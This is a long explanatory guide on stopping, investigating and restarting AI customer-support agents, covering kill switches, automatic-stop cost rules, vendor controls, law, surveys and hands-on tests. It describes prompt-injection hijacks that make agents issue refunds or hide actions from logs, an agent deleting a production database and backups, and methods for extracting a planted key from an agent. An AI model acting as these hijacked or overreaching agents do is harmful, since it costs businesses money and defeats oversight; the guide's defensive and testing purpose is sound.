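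Rotating a credential locks out anyone who stole it but not the agent, because the gateway or broker gives the agent the new one. MintMCP picks up a replacement from an outside secret store within about five minutes. Rotation is the right response to a leaked key, but a hijacked agent would go on issuing refunds with the new key.

People are reluctant to revoke a credential that several systems share. If the shop's website and its accounting software use the same order-system key as the agent, cancelling the key takes all three offline. Staff may spend much of their 20 minutes arguing about whether to do it. Giving each agent a separate key takes very little work beforehand and lets staff cut off the agent without disrupting the other systems.

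Finally, some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall an email, and money refunded to an impostor's card is probably gone. Meta could cancel the Instagram reset links that its tool had already sent, because a link does nothing until someone uses it. A platform can make refunds cancellable too by holding each one for 45 minutes before passing it to the payment service. In the 31-minute example, every wrong refund would still be waiting when staff stopped the agent. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since they often wait days for a card refund. The stop also has to cancel the waiting refunds, or the program that holds them will pay them out on schedule.

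### An order for stopping

Civic's advice is to revoke access immediately and investigate afterwards. That is sound if the alternative is to leave the agent running during the investigation, but revoking every credential isn't always the best first move. Someone has to sign in again to reconnect a mailbox, and the platform may need the same token to find out which emails the agent sent. For a misbehaving agent, the shop and its platform could proceed like this:

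1. Switch off the tools that can do harm, here refunds and outgoing email. This takes one setting and is easy to reverse.
2. Send new messages to staff.
3. Mark the agent as stopped, so that nothing restarts it, then pause its sessions and the programs it started. Hold its scheduled jobs and unpaid refunds.
4. Revoke any credential that the agent or a thief may have copied. If nobody can rule out a copy, revoke it.
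5. Try a harmless operation with each revoked credential to confirm that it fails, and look in the mail and payment records for anything that went out after the stop.

If the evidence points to stolen tokens, the platform should revoke them first, because a thief can use them without the agent's tools. If the shop pasted in an API key, the platform has to reach someone there who can cancel it, so it needs that person's phone number before an incident.

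The first step should take seconds. If it requires searching through a dozen settings pages, it would be better for the platform to offer one button that carries out the first three steps together.

### Handing over to staff

Customers keep writing after a kill switch stops the agent. If 100 messages arrive each hour and an employee can answer 12, the shop would need nine people to keep up. Two would fall behind by 76 messages an hour, and after five hours 380 messages would be unanswered.

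A fixed automatic reply helps because it needs no model. It can confirm the message arrived and give an honest estimate of when a person will answer. Simple rules can also move urgent messages, such as a request to cancel an order that ships that afternoon, to the front of the queue. If staff know the fault affects only refunds, they might let the agent keep answering delivery questions. But after a prompt injection, they should treat everything the agent writes as suspect.

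Conversations the agent left unfinished need the most care. The platform can list them from the log, with the last completed step and anything the agent promised. Without this list, a customer who was promised a refund may wait for one that nobody has sent, or get it twice. If the fault was in the identity check, staff can't trust the "verified" mark on a conversation and should check the customer's identity again before discussing an order.

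### Keeping the evidence

Measures that protect customers in normal operation can destroy evidence in an incident. A platform that deletes each sandbox at the end of its session also deletes the program the agent wrote. On Anthropic's platform, deleting a session removes its log. Pausing sessions is therefore better than deleting them. Civic's broadest stop deletes all the agent's connections, but its procedure has the user export the audit log afterwards, so the log evidently survives. MintMCP treats deletion as a last resort because someone has to rebuild whatever an administrator deletes.

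Before anyone changes or restarts anything, the platform should copy the following to storage that the agent and its harness can't write to:

- the log, including the full text of the emails and tool results that the agent read
- the instructions, settings and model version in use at the time
- the agent's saved memory
- the paused sandbox's files
- the mail, payment and order systems' own records of the agent's requests

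The last item lets investigators check the platform's log against records the platform doesn't control. The copy will contain customers' private messages, so only the investigators should have access to it.

The record should also cover the stop itself. MintMCP logs who used its kill switch and the state before and after. If the shop knows the exact minute of the stop, it can separate refunds the agent started before it from any that got through afterward.

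An agent's own account of an incident is weak evidence. Yue's agent wrote that it had violated her instruction and promised it wouldn't happen again. The model produced that text the same way it produced its earlier messages, and the text may not describe what caused the deletions. Yue wasn't sure of the cause. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

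### Starting again

Turning the agent back on can repeat the incident. The email that hijacked it may still be in the mailbox, unread or unanswered, and the agent will read it again. Before restarting the agent, staff should move that email somewhere the agent can't read, search for copies from other senders, and remove anything the agent saved to memory during the incident.

MuleSoft promises in its announcement that a single Restore returns an agent to "the exact state it held before the freeze". This is convenient after a false alarm because conversations continue where they stopped, but after a prompt injection the restored state includes the injected text. OpenClaw's recovered sub-agents also continue from their existing transcripts, and Civic doesn't guarantee that revocation clears what the agent has already read. It is safer to start new sessions and let staff finish the old conversations.

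Some switches also restore all access at once. When an administrator turns MintMCP's gateway back on, traffic resumes immediately and most clients reconnect automatically. A hijacked session that is still running gets its tools back too, so staff should end such sessions before turning the gateway back on. An agent behind Okta's gateway has to authenticate again after reactivation, but this confirms only the agent's identity, not whether it is still hijacked.

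Civic recommends working out which restriction would have prevented the harm, adding it, then reconnecting the agent with only the tools it needs. The shop can test the new restriction by sending the original harmful email to a copy of the agent whose refund tool moves no money. If the copy still requests the refund, the model remains vulnerable, but the shop can restart the agent as long as the order system now rejects the request.

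The agent can then return in stages. It might spend a day looking up orders and drafting replies for staff to send, then send its own replies, and regain the ability to issue refunds last. The platform should also limit how fast it releases the backlog. Releasing all 380 waiting messages at once would lead to about 76 refunds within a short time, which would trigger an alert set at 34 an hour even without an attack. If the platform adds 40 old messages an hour to the usual 100, the agent makes about 28 refunds an hour and clears the backlog in nine and a half hours. Before each message goes to the agent, a program should check whether an employee has already answered it or refunded the order.

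## Who should stop an agent, and how quickly?

In the 31-minute refund example, staff spent 20 minutes deciding what to do. If the monitor had switched off refunds automatically, the agent would have run for about 11 minutes, and the shop would have lost around 900 dollars instead of 2,600. A program also works at night and responds to the fiftieth alert the same way it responds to the first.

Some harm happens too fast for anyone to read an alert first. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a story that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told at ServiceNow's conference in May, about an agent with too much access that deleted a company's production database and every backup in nine seconds. An automatic stop would also have come too late if its monitor took ten seconds to react. Only a limit set beforehand, such as denying the agent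 permission to delete backups, can protect against harm this fast.

The main argument against automatic stops is that most alerts are false. If each of the detector's 24 daily false alarms shut down the shop's agent for 20 minutes, the agent would be off for eight hours a day.

An automatic stop also gives outsiders a way to switch the agent off. Someone who wants to hurt the shop could send emails full of obvious injections, perhaps in the week before Christmas. The injections only have to set off the detector, which is much easier than fooling the model. The platform can reduce this risk by letting a suspicious email stop only its own conversation. It can reserve wider automatic stops for evidence that an outsider can't easily produce, such as a payment with no matching refund request in the log.

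### What MuleSoft and ServiceNow argue

MuleSoft argues that a person should decide whether to stop an agent, and that it shouldn't happen "silently in the background". This position suits its product, Omni Gateway, which includes an Agent Kill Switch that staff use to quarantine agents by hand. MuleSoft says that because the gateway records each agent's identity, owner and scope, the person on duty can see what an agent is connected to and stop it while leaving the others running. This is a good argument for doubtful cases during office hours, but MuleSoft doesn't explain who would make the decision at night.

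ServiceNow's president, Amit Zavery, says that stand-alone AI products can't "govern the system as a whole". A dispute over someone's pay, for example, may involve the finance, legal and HR departments, each with agents from a different vendor. ServiceNow sells AI Control Tower, which catalogues a company's agents, including those that run on other vendors' services, and can pause, redirect or stop any of them.

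In Zavery's demonstration, a hidden instruction told an agent to set the shipping price to one dollar and keep the change out of the log. A person had to press a single button to revoke the agent's permissions, trace what it had done and open a high-priority incident, so the two companies disagree less than their marketing suggests.

Central control makes sense for a company that has lost track of its agents, though a shop with one agent has little need for it. MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 chief information security officers, fewer than half of whom could identify every agent running in their company. But a central switch can stop only the agents connected to it, and an intruder who gets into it could stop them all.

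### A rule based on expected cost

Whether to wait for a person depends on three quantities:

- p is the probability that the alert is real.
- D is the damage the agent would do before a person decides.
- C is the cost of a needless stop.

Waiting costs p × D on average. Stopping immediately costs (1 − p) × C on average, because a stop is needless only if the alert is false. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, which gives a simple rule. The platform should stop the agent automatically if

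p × D > C

or, equivalently, if p is greater than C/D. The simple version slightly overstates the cost of stopping, so it errs towards waiting.

Suppose the shop's agent suddenly refunds 50 dollars for every message. That comes to 5,000 dollars an hour, so if staff take 20 minutes to decide, D is about 1,667 dollars. The platform could respond in three ways:

- **Hold the refunds.** The platform keeps them for 20 minutes and releases them if the alarm is false. Suppose each delay costs 25 cents in complaints. Even if all 33 messages in that time led to legitimate refunds, C would be about 8 dollars.
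- **Pause the agent.** Staff answer the 33 messages. An employee who costs 24 dollars an hour and answers 12 messages spends 2 dollars on each, so C is about 67 dollars.
- **Pause the agent and revoke its credentials.** If it takes four hours to reconnect everything, staff have to answer 400 messages, and C is 800 dollars.

Suppose instead that a second model flags a single reply because it seems to promise a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. If the flag is right and the reply goes out, the shop honours the promise and loses 18 dollars. Holding the reply for 20 minutes costs 25 cents.

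| Automatic response | Refund burst: stop if p is above | Doubtful reply: stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the refunds or the reply | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Pause the agent | 4% | Never worthwhile |
| Pause it and revoke its credentials | 48% | Never worthwhile |

About one in sixteen of the detector's alerts was real. At that rate, the platform should hold the doubtful reply but keep the agent running. Pausing the agent would cost 67 dollars to prevent an 18-dollar loss, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the flag were certain to be right. Several similar flags within an hour would change the calculation, because the agent might be repeating the mistake with every customer.

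For the refund burst, even a 6% chance that the alarm is real would justify pausing the agent, though not revoking its credentials. A burst is probably stronger evidence than a typical alert. Holding the refunds is worthwhile even if 199 in 200 such alarms are false. Reversible, partial stops have low thresholds because a mistaken one does little harm.

They also give an attacker less to gain. Ten fake injections would cost the shop $2.50 if each held a single reply, and about $670 if each paused the agent.

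The rule depends on good estimates of p and D. A platform can estimate p by counting how many past alerts of each type were real, but a new platform has no such record. Some damage is also hard to value in dollars. If a reply might give a customer's home address to a stranger, D is far more than 18 dollars, and the platform should hold the reply even on slight suspicion.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

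Sometimes the person who receives an alert can't tell whether it is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for such cases, which the company published in August, after its models had breached Hugging Face. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

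OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause, even if everyone meets the targets.

The rule covers OpenAI's own training, testing and internal use of its most capable models, but not the support agents that other companies build on them. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

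According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although OpenAI's engineers improved the system after learning what the breach looked like. Axios also reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", so OpenAI doesn't think leaving the decision to a human is the best permanent arrangement for the worst cases.

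A support platform could adopt the default in OpenAI's rule, under which an agent stops unless someone proves that nothing is wrong. Many companies instead let an agent keep running until someone proves there is a problem. OpenAI still relies on people to carry out the pause, but a platform could use a timer that pauses the agent if nobody has cleared the alert.

Thirty minutes is too long for the refund burst, which would cost the shop 2,500 dollars in that time. The platform could hold refunds immediately and start the timer, then pause the whole agent if nobody clears the alert within thirty minutes. It should do this only for serious alerts, because if the timer applied to all 24 daily false alarms, someone would have to clear one every hour, day and night.

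### Who can stop what

The platform, the shop and the model provider each control a different part of the agent:

| | Can stop | Can't stop | Probably knows best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Sessions, programs and scheduled jobs, for one tenant or for all | Someone using a pasted API key that only the shop can cancel | What the agent did |
| Shop | The agent's access to the mailbox, order system and payment service | The platform's own programs | Whether a burst of refunds has an innocent cause |
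| Model provider | A conversation, or the platform's access to the model | Programs already running, and emails already sent | How the model reached its decision |

The shop should know how to disable the agent's account in its order system, because the platform may be slow to answer the phone.

Model providers have begun to stop some agents automatically. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether customers' agents are following their users' instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. It can block a conversation only if the harness calls the model through the Responses interface in a way that lets OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Other Responses requests can produce alerts but no automatic stop, and the system doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions interface. Two support platforms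 that use the same model may therefore have different protection.

The check runs alongside the agent's work, so a refund may go through before OpenAI blocks the conversation. If the "request_paused" field in OpenAI's alert is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent's programs may still be running. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending actions for that conversation, keep the records and have a responsible person review any changes already made. These alerts go to whoever runs the OpenAI project, normally the platform, so the shop finds out only if the platform passes them on.

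A provider can also cut off many shops at once. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* advises companies to prepare for a provider going offline by making sure they can switch to another vendor's model or to an open-source model on their own servers. This is sensible, although the replacement may be less resistant to prompt injection.

Automatically switching to another company's model could undo a safety stop. If OpenAI blocks a conversation because an email has hijacked the agent, the second model would read the same email and could be hijacked too. OpenAI returns a specific error code for these blocks, so a harness can be set to switch models after an outage but stop after a block.

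### At two in the morning

The shop's agent runs all night, when none of the shop's five employees are working. If the refund burst starts at 2 am and nobody sees the alert until 8, the shop loses 30,000 dollars. The platform may have an engineer on duty, but that engineer might hesitate to interrupt a customer's business without permission.

The shop and the platform can settle this beforehand in writing. Their agreement might include these rules:

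- If the agent makes more than 34 refunds in an hour, the platform holds further refunds automatically and phones the owner.
- If nobody at the shop clears the alert within 30 minutes, the platform's engineer pauses the agent.
- If the payment service reports a refund that doesn't match any request in the log, the platform pauses the agent immediately.
- Only the owner or a named deputy can allow the agent to restart.

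Specific numbers matter because a term like "unusual activity" leaves a tired engineer to decide what is unusual. The agreement should also state that the shop won't blame anyone for a needless stop made under these rules. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a passage from the EU's AI Act under which the people who oversee a high-risk system should have the "necessary competence, training and authority". A competent, trained engineer who has to wake a manager for permission to stop the agent still lacks the authority.

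A written rule may still fail the first time anyone uses it, so the platform and the shop should rehearse it. At a quiet hour, the platform could queue a refund for a dummy order, trigger the alert and time each step. Staff would then check that:

- the dummy refund didn't go out
- no monitor restarted the agent
- new mail reached a person
- the owner's phone number still worked

The rehearsal also measures how long the decision takes, which until then is only an estimate. If it takes 50 minutes instead of 20, the refund burst would cost about 4,200 dollars before anyone stopped it. At least one rehearsal should take place at night without warning. The platform should repeat the rehearsal whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because the existing switch may not cover that tool.

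### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". At the shop, a safe state would have to mean that no refund was left half finished.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market when its rules start generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

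Even then, the duty won't cover an ordinary support agent. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list in Annex III is exhaustive and that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is included. The list covers areas such as policing, recruitment and credit scoring, but not answering questions about orders or issuing refunds. An agent that helps people fill in a loan application isn't high-risk either, provided it plays no part in assessing their creditworthiness.

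The draft guidelines classify a call-centre system as high-risk if it infers customers' emotions from their voices, even if it does so only to decide when to transfer an angry caller to a person. An agent that only reads email would presumably fall outside this category, because it has no voice to analyse. Adding human approval doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

The Act's transparency obligations already apply. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendments generally left them in place from 2 August 2026. They include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but they don't require a stop control. MuleSoft advertises its kill switch's audit log as evidence of compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements, but an ordinary support desk has no reason to buy the kill switch for that purpose.

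In the United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a duty to maintain shutdown controls, but it is only a bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to a company that meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates such a system.
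- It offers the technology to others, for example through a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least 500 million dollars from the technology in the previous year.

The shop and most support platforms would fall well below the revenue threshold. The largest model providers would be covered, and a very large support platform built on one of their models might be too.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual accounts and shut the whole system down. They would have 15 days to report serious incidents, such as interference with a shutdown or unintended behaviour that causes at least $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

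The bill also directs the department to consider graduated measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving work to an earlier version. Holding refunds before pausing the agent is a similar approach. The department would have to publish, within 180 days, voluntary shutdown standards that smaller platforms could also use.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Otherwise, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

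## How can a customer check what a platform claims?

No law yet requires an ordinary support platform to have a working stop control, so a shop has to check for itself whether the platform has one before giving it access to the shop's mailbox. The shop can start with what the platform has published, though this is often very little.

### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) records what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. Twelve are chat assistants, five are browser agents and 13 are enterprise platforms, including those of Salesforce, HubSpot, ServiceNow and Microsoft. The Index leaves out agents built for a single kind of work, and it does not include Intercom's Fin.

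Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Each researcher completed particular fields for every agent, and a second researcher reviewed each entry. They used documentation, websites, papers and demos, but didn't test whether any control worked. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

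Across all the fields, 17% had no public information. Of the 240 fields that concern safety, such as sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents, 135 (56%) had none. Enterprise platforms did worst, with 69 of their 104 safety fields empty.

The Index found documented sandboxing for nine agents, mostly coding tools and browser agents. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described optional guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment. For many of them, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents had none, including three enterprise products from HubSpot, IBM and n8n. Some enterprise platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

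A platform may have a control that the AI Agent Index doesn't list. The Index's *Agentforce* entry, on Salesforce's agent platform, has "None found" for usage monitoring, yet Techzine had described Salesforce's analytics tools for Agentforce before the Index's cut-off. The only stop the entry records is that a user can decline to approve an action. The Index also contains mistakes. In its ServiceNow entry, the field for emergency stops repeats the text about how the agent displays its reasoning, apparently a copying error.

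The entries also stop at the end of 2025. The AI Agent Index home page still offered the 2025 edition in June 2026, and there seems to be no later one. ServiceNow has since demonstrated a kill switch, and Salesforce's MuleSoft now markets one, though MuleSoft's setup guide covers less than its announcement. The Index is most useful to a shop as a list of questions to ask a platform, since the platform may have an answer it never published.

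### What an audit or certificate establishes

Platforms disclose more about general security audits. The Agentforce entry lists a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO 27001 certificate and a bug bounty, but "None found" for sandboxing and outside testing of the agent. A salesperson who is asked about sandboxing or agent testing may cite the report, certificate or bounty instead, so it helps to know what each one covers.

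| Assurance | What it establishes | Does it show that the agent can't read its credentials? | Does it show that a stop works in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An auditor judged the company's controls well designed on a particular date | Only the design, and only if the report includes that control | Only the design, and only if the report includes a stop |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The auditor also tested whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months | It can, if the auditor tested that control | Only if the company set a time limit and the auditor tested it |
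| ISO 27001 | A certification body found that the company has a working system for managing security risks | No | No |
| Penetration test | Hired testers tried to break in, within an agreed scope and time | For the attacks they tried, if the scope included the agent's environment | Rarely, unless the company asked them to time it |
| Bug bounty | The company pays outsiders who report flaws | No | No |

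In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own controls and the auditor assesses them against general criteria, so a platform can get a clean report that never mentions agents. Only security is compulsory, so the audit may not cover availability, confidentiality or privacy. The shop should ask for the full report, which companies usually share under a confidentiality agreement, and search it for the agent product by name. It should also check which exceptions the auditor found, which controls customers must operate themselves, and which suppliers the audit left out. If the model provider was left out, the audit didn't cover what happens to customers' emails at that provider.

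ISO 27001 is a standard for how a company manages security. Auditors check whether the company identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own work. Each certificate has a stated scope, which may cover only one office or product and leave out the support agent.

A penetration test comes closest to answering the question about credentials, because the testers can attack the agent directly. A firm called PacketLabs tested HubSpot's Breeze agents, which include one for customer support, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* reports that the testers rated the overall risk low but that HubSpot hadn't fully fixed prompt injection. Adversa sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding problems. Still, a product can evidently pass a penetration test and remain vulnerable to prompt injection,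 so a shop should ask for the test's scope and the list of unfixed findings. An outside test that publishes its failed attempts, as Pluto Security's did for Anthropic's platform, is more useful than a one-line result.

A bug bounty gives skilled outsiders a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it. But a lack of reports may mean that nobody looked, and a kill switch that takes twenty minutes to stop an agent may not count as a flaw under the programme's rules.

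### Official guidance

The trust page for HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* lists three documents under "Security Controls". One is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and the other two are from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. Neither organisation certifies companies against these documents, so a customer can learn from the list which advice HubSpot says it uses, but little about how well HubSpot applies it.

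Under NIST's voluntary 2023 framework, organisations should have a way to disengage or deactivate an AI system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The framework sets no time limit, so an agent that takes an hour to stop could still meet this recommendation. A shop can test whether an agent stops, but it has to decide for itself what delay is acceptable.

OWASP's 2025 list of the top risks for language-model applications advises developers to keep credentials out of the model's instructions, give each tool the fewest permissions it needs, and have the receiving system check authorisation instead of trusting the model. A customer can partly test all three by asking the agent for its instructions, reading the permissions on the consent screen, and asking the agent for another person's order.

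In joint guidelines issued in 2023, the British and American cyber agencies and their partners in other countries advised operators to monitor an AI system's inputs and behaviour and to plan for incidents. A customer can't see most of that work, but can test the monitoring by causing a harmless fault and waiting to see whether anyone notices.

The *Agent Platform Security Checklist* has no official standing, but its items are easier to check. They include credentials that expire within about an hour, a timestamped record of every tool call, and configuration files that the agent can't change or carry into the next session. The checklist has no item on stopping an agent.

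### Surveys about rogue agents

Vendors often cite two figures, 35% from WRITER and 60% from Kiteworks, as evidence that companies can't stop their agents. Both figures can be traced to their sources, but neither quite supports that claim.

WRITER, which sells an agent platform, surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in the US and Europe between December 2025 and January 2026. Its press release says that 35% of executives "aren't very confident" they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was causing financial or reputational damage. This figure measures executives' confidence, and few of them would operate a kill switch themselves. The 35% might also include executives who were fairly confident.

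WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) says that 35% of respondents "couldn't immediately" shut down a rogue agent. Wondrasek's *The 35% Problem* (2026) overstates this as 35% of organisations that "cannot shut down" one, and gives the wrong dates for the survey. The download page for WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) says that 23% of executives can't stop a rogue agent. The two WRITER figures may count different answers to the same question, but WRITER doesn't explain the difference. The survey is best read as marketing research, because Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents it as work for a client.

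The finding that 60% had no kill switch in place comes from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), based on a late 2025 survey of 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders, nearly all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Kiteworks takes this to mean that they could not terminate a misbehaving agent quickly. The company sells products that control how companies share data, and it discloses that AI helped to analyse the survey data and generate the report's text.

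A second survey of 459 people followed in spring 2026. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) gives the share of organisations without a kill switch as 70% in some places and 79% in another. According to a note, the 70% figure concerns a formal, documented capability, so a company whose engineers could shut the agent down might still count as having no switch. Only 64% of the organisations had deployed AI at all. If every organisation with a switch was among them, 30 out of every 64 deployers had one and about 53% didn't, which is still more than half but far below 79%. Kiteworks concludes that the gap has widened since its forecast, but this is hard to establish from two different samples and a figure that varies within one report.

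The most useful survey is from ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff that sells training and certificates but not agents. It polled more than 3,400 professionals, and 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation has a documented shutdown process and tests it regularly. Some of the 56% probably work in jobs where they wouldn't know, but a customer can't rely much on a shutdown that nobody has timed.

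### Preparing a trial account

A shop can learn more about its platform from a day of testing than from any of these surveys. It needs a trial account, a mailbox with invented customers, and a small test order system that records the time and content of every request. A freelance programmer could probably build that system in a day. The shop should attack only accounts it owns, and it should get the platform's permission first, because many terms of service restrict security testing.

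Every test also needs a check that it could have failed. If the agent never mentions a planted secret because the connector was switched off, the test doesn't show whether the agent would reveal the secret with the connector on.

### Plant a fake secret

The shop gives the platform a long random string as the API key for the test order system. It asks the agent to look up a dummy order and confirms that the key arrives with the request. Then it tries to extract the key, both by email and from the staff side. It can ask the agent for its instructions, its settings and the headers of its last request, including in reversed or encoded form, since a filter may recognise only the exact string. If the agent can run programs, the shop also asks it to print its environment variables and list its files. Afterwards, the shop searches the replies, internal notes and logs for the original string and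 its reversed and encoded forms.

If the key turns up in a reply or in a program's output, the agent can read its credentials, whatever certificates the platform holds. If the key appears only in a log, the agent may be safe, but anyone who can read the log can get the key.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because a trick that works 3% of the time would still fail 100 times in a row about once in twenty, and an attacker can also send 100 emails. The shop should also ask the platform which component adds the key to requests and whether the agent can reach it. A clear answer backed by a clean test is good evidence. Neither shows how the platform encrypts the key in storage or which employees can decrypt it. The shop needs the SOC 2 report or a written answer for that.

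In a second version, the test order system copies the key into an order's notes field. If the agent repeats the key to the customer, the platform doesn't filter secrets out of responses, so the shop's real order system must never return a key.

### Try to cross between two tenants

The shop opens two trial accounts, A and B, as if they were separate companies. In each account, it puts a different nonsense phrase in the help articles, past conversations, order notes and the agent's memory, if it has one. After confirming that A's agent can find A's phrases, it asks B's agent for them. It also asks both agents the same question in the same words, in case the platform reuses stored answers. If the platform offers an API, the shop can use B's key to request one of A's conversations by its ID.

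If any of A's phrases appears in B, the platform has failed to provide the most basic separation between accounts, and the shop should report the flaw and look for another platform. If none does, data probably can't pass between these two accounts by the ordinary routes. The test can't find a faulty query in a feature the shop didn't use, and it doesn't test whether code could escape from the sandbox. Trial accounts may also run on different servers from paying ones.

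Repeating the test with two customers of the same account takes a few more minutes. This second test may matter more, because an agent is more likely to confuse two people who write to the same shop.

### Break a connector

For this test the shop makes its order system fail in three ways, one at a time:

1. It rejects the key with a 401 error, as it would after someone cancelled the key.
2. It accepts requests but never answers.
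3. It answers normally but returns a blank record for every order.

Each time, the shop emails the agent about an order, then notes what the customer is told, when an alert arrives and who receives it. It should also change the test mailbox's password, which cuts off Gmail access, and check whether the alert goes somewhere other than that mailbox. At 100 messages an hour, about 25 customers will have written by the time a fifteen-minute alert arrives.

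Most platforms should notice the first two faults. The blank record is harder to notice because every request appears to succeed. An agent that invents a delivery date here would do the same to real customers. Once the shop has repaired the connector, it should check that the agent answers each waiting message exactly once.

A quick alert shows that the platform monitors this connection, but not that anyone would notice refunds going to the wrong people. Detecting misdirected refunds requires comparing them with the shop's own records.

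### Stop an agent mid-task

To test the platform's stop control, the shop asks the agent to look up 60 dummy orders one after another, and has its order system wait a few seconds before each answer so that the task lasts several minutes. Partway through, someone presses stop and notes the exact time. The shop then compares that time with the time of the last request in its own log. It uses its own log because the platform's dashboard may show "stopped" as soon as someone presses the button, even if the agent is still sending requests.

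Suppose requests arrive every four seconds and the last one comes six seconds after the stop. The next would have arrived at ten seconds, so the agent lost access between six and ten seconds after the stop. The shop can get a more precise figure by shortening the wait between requests.

The test should include work that might continue after the agent is stopped, such as a follow-up email scheduled for the next morning and a queued dummy refund. The shop leaves the agent off overnight and checks its mail and order logs the next day. A request at 3 am could mean that a scheduler kept running despite the stop or that a monitor restarted the agent.

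One successful stop proves that the control can work. Ten are better evidence that it works reliably, but a control that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten trials about one time in eighteen. The shop should judge the platform by its slowest stop, not the average, and repeat the test after any major change to the product.

The result applies only to the task the shop tried. Stopping order lookups within ten seconds doesn't show that the platform would stop a program running in a sandbox, or that a stolen token would stop working. The ten seconds also don't include the time somebody needs to notice a problem and reach the button. The shop can measure that delay by having a colleague start the task unannounced on a Saturday night.
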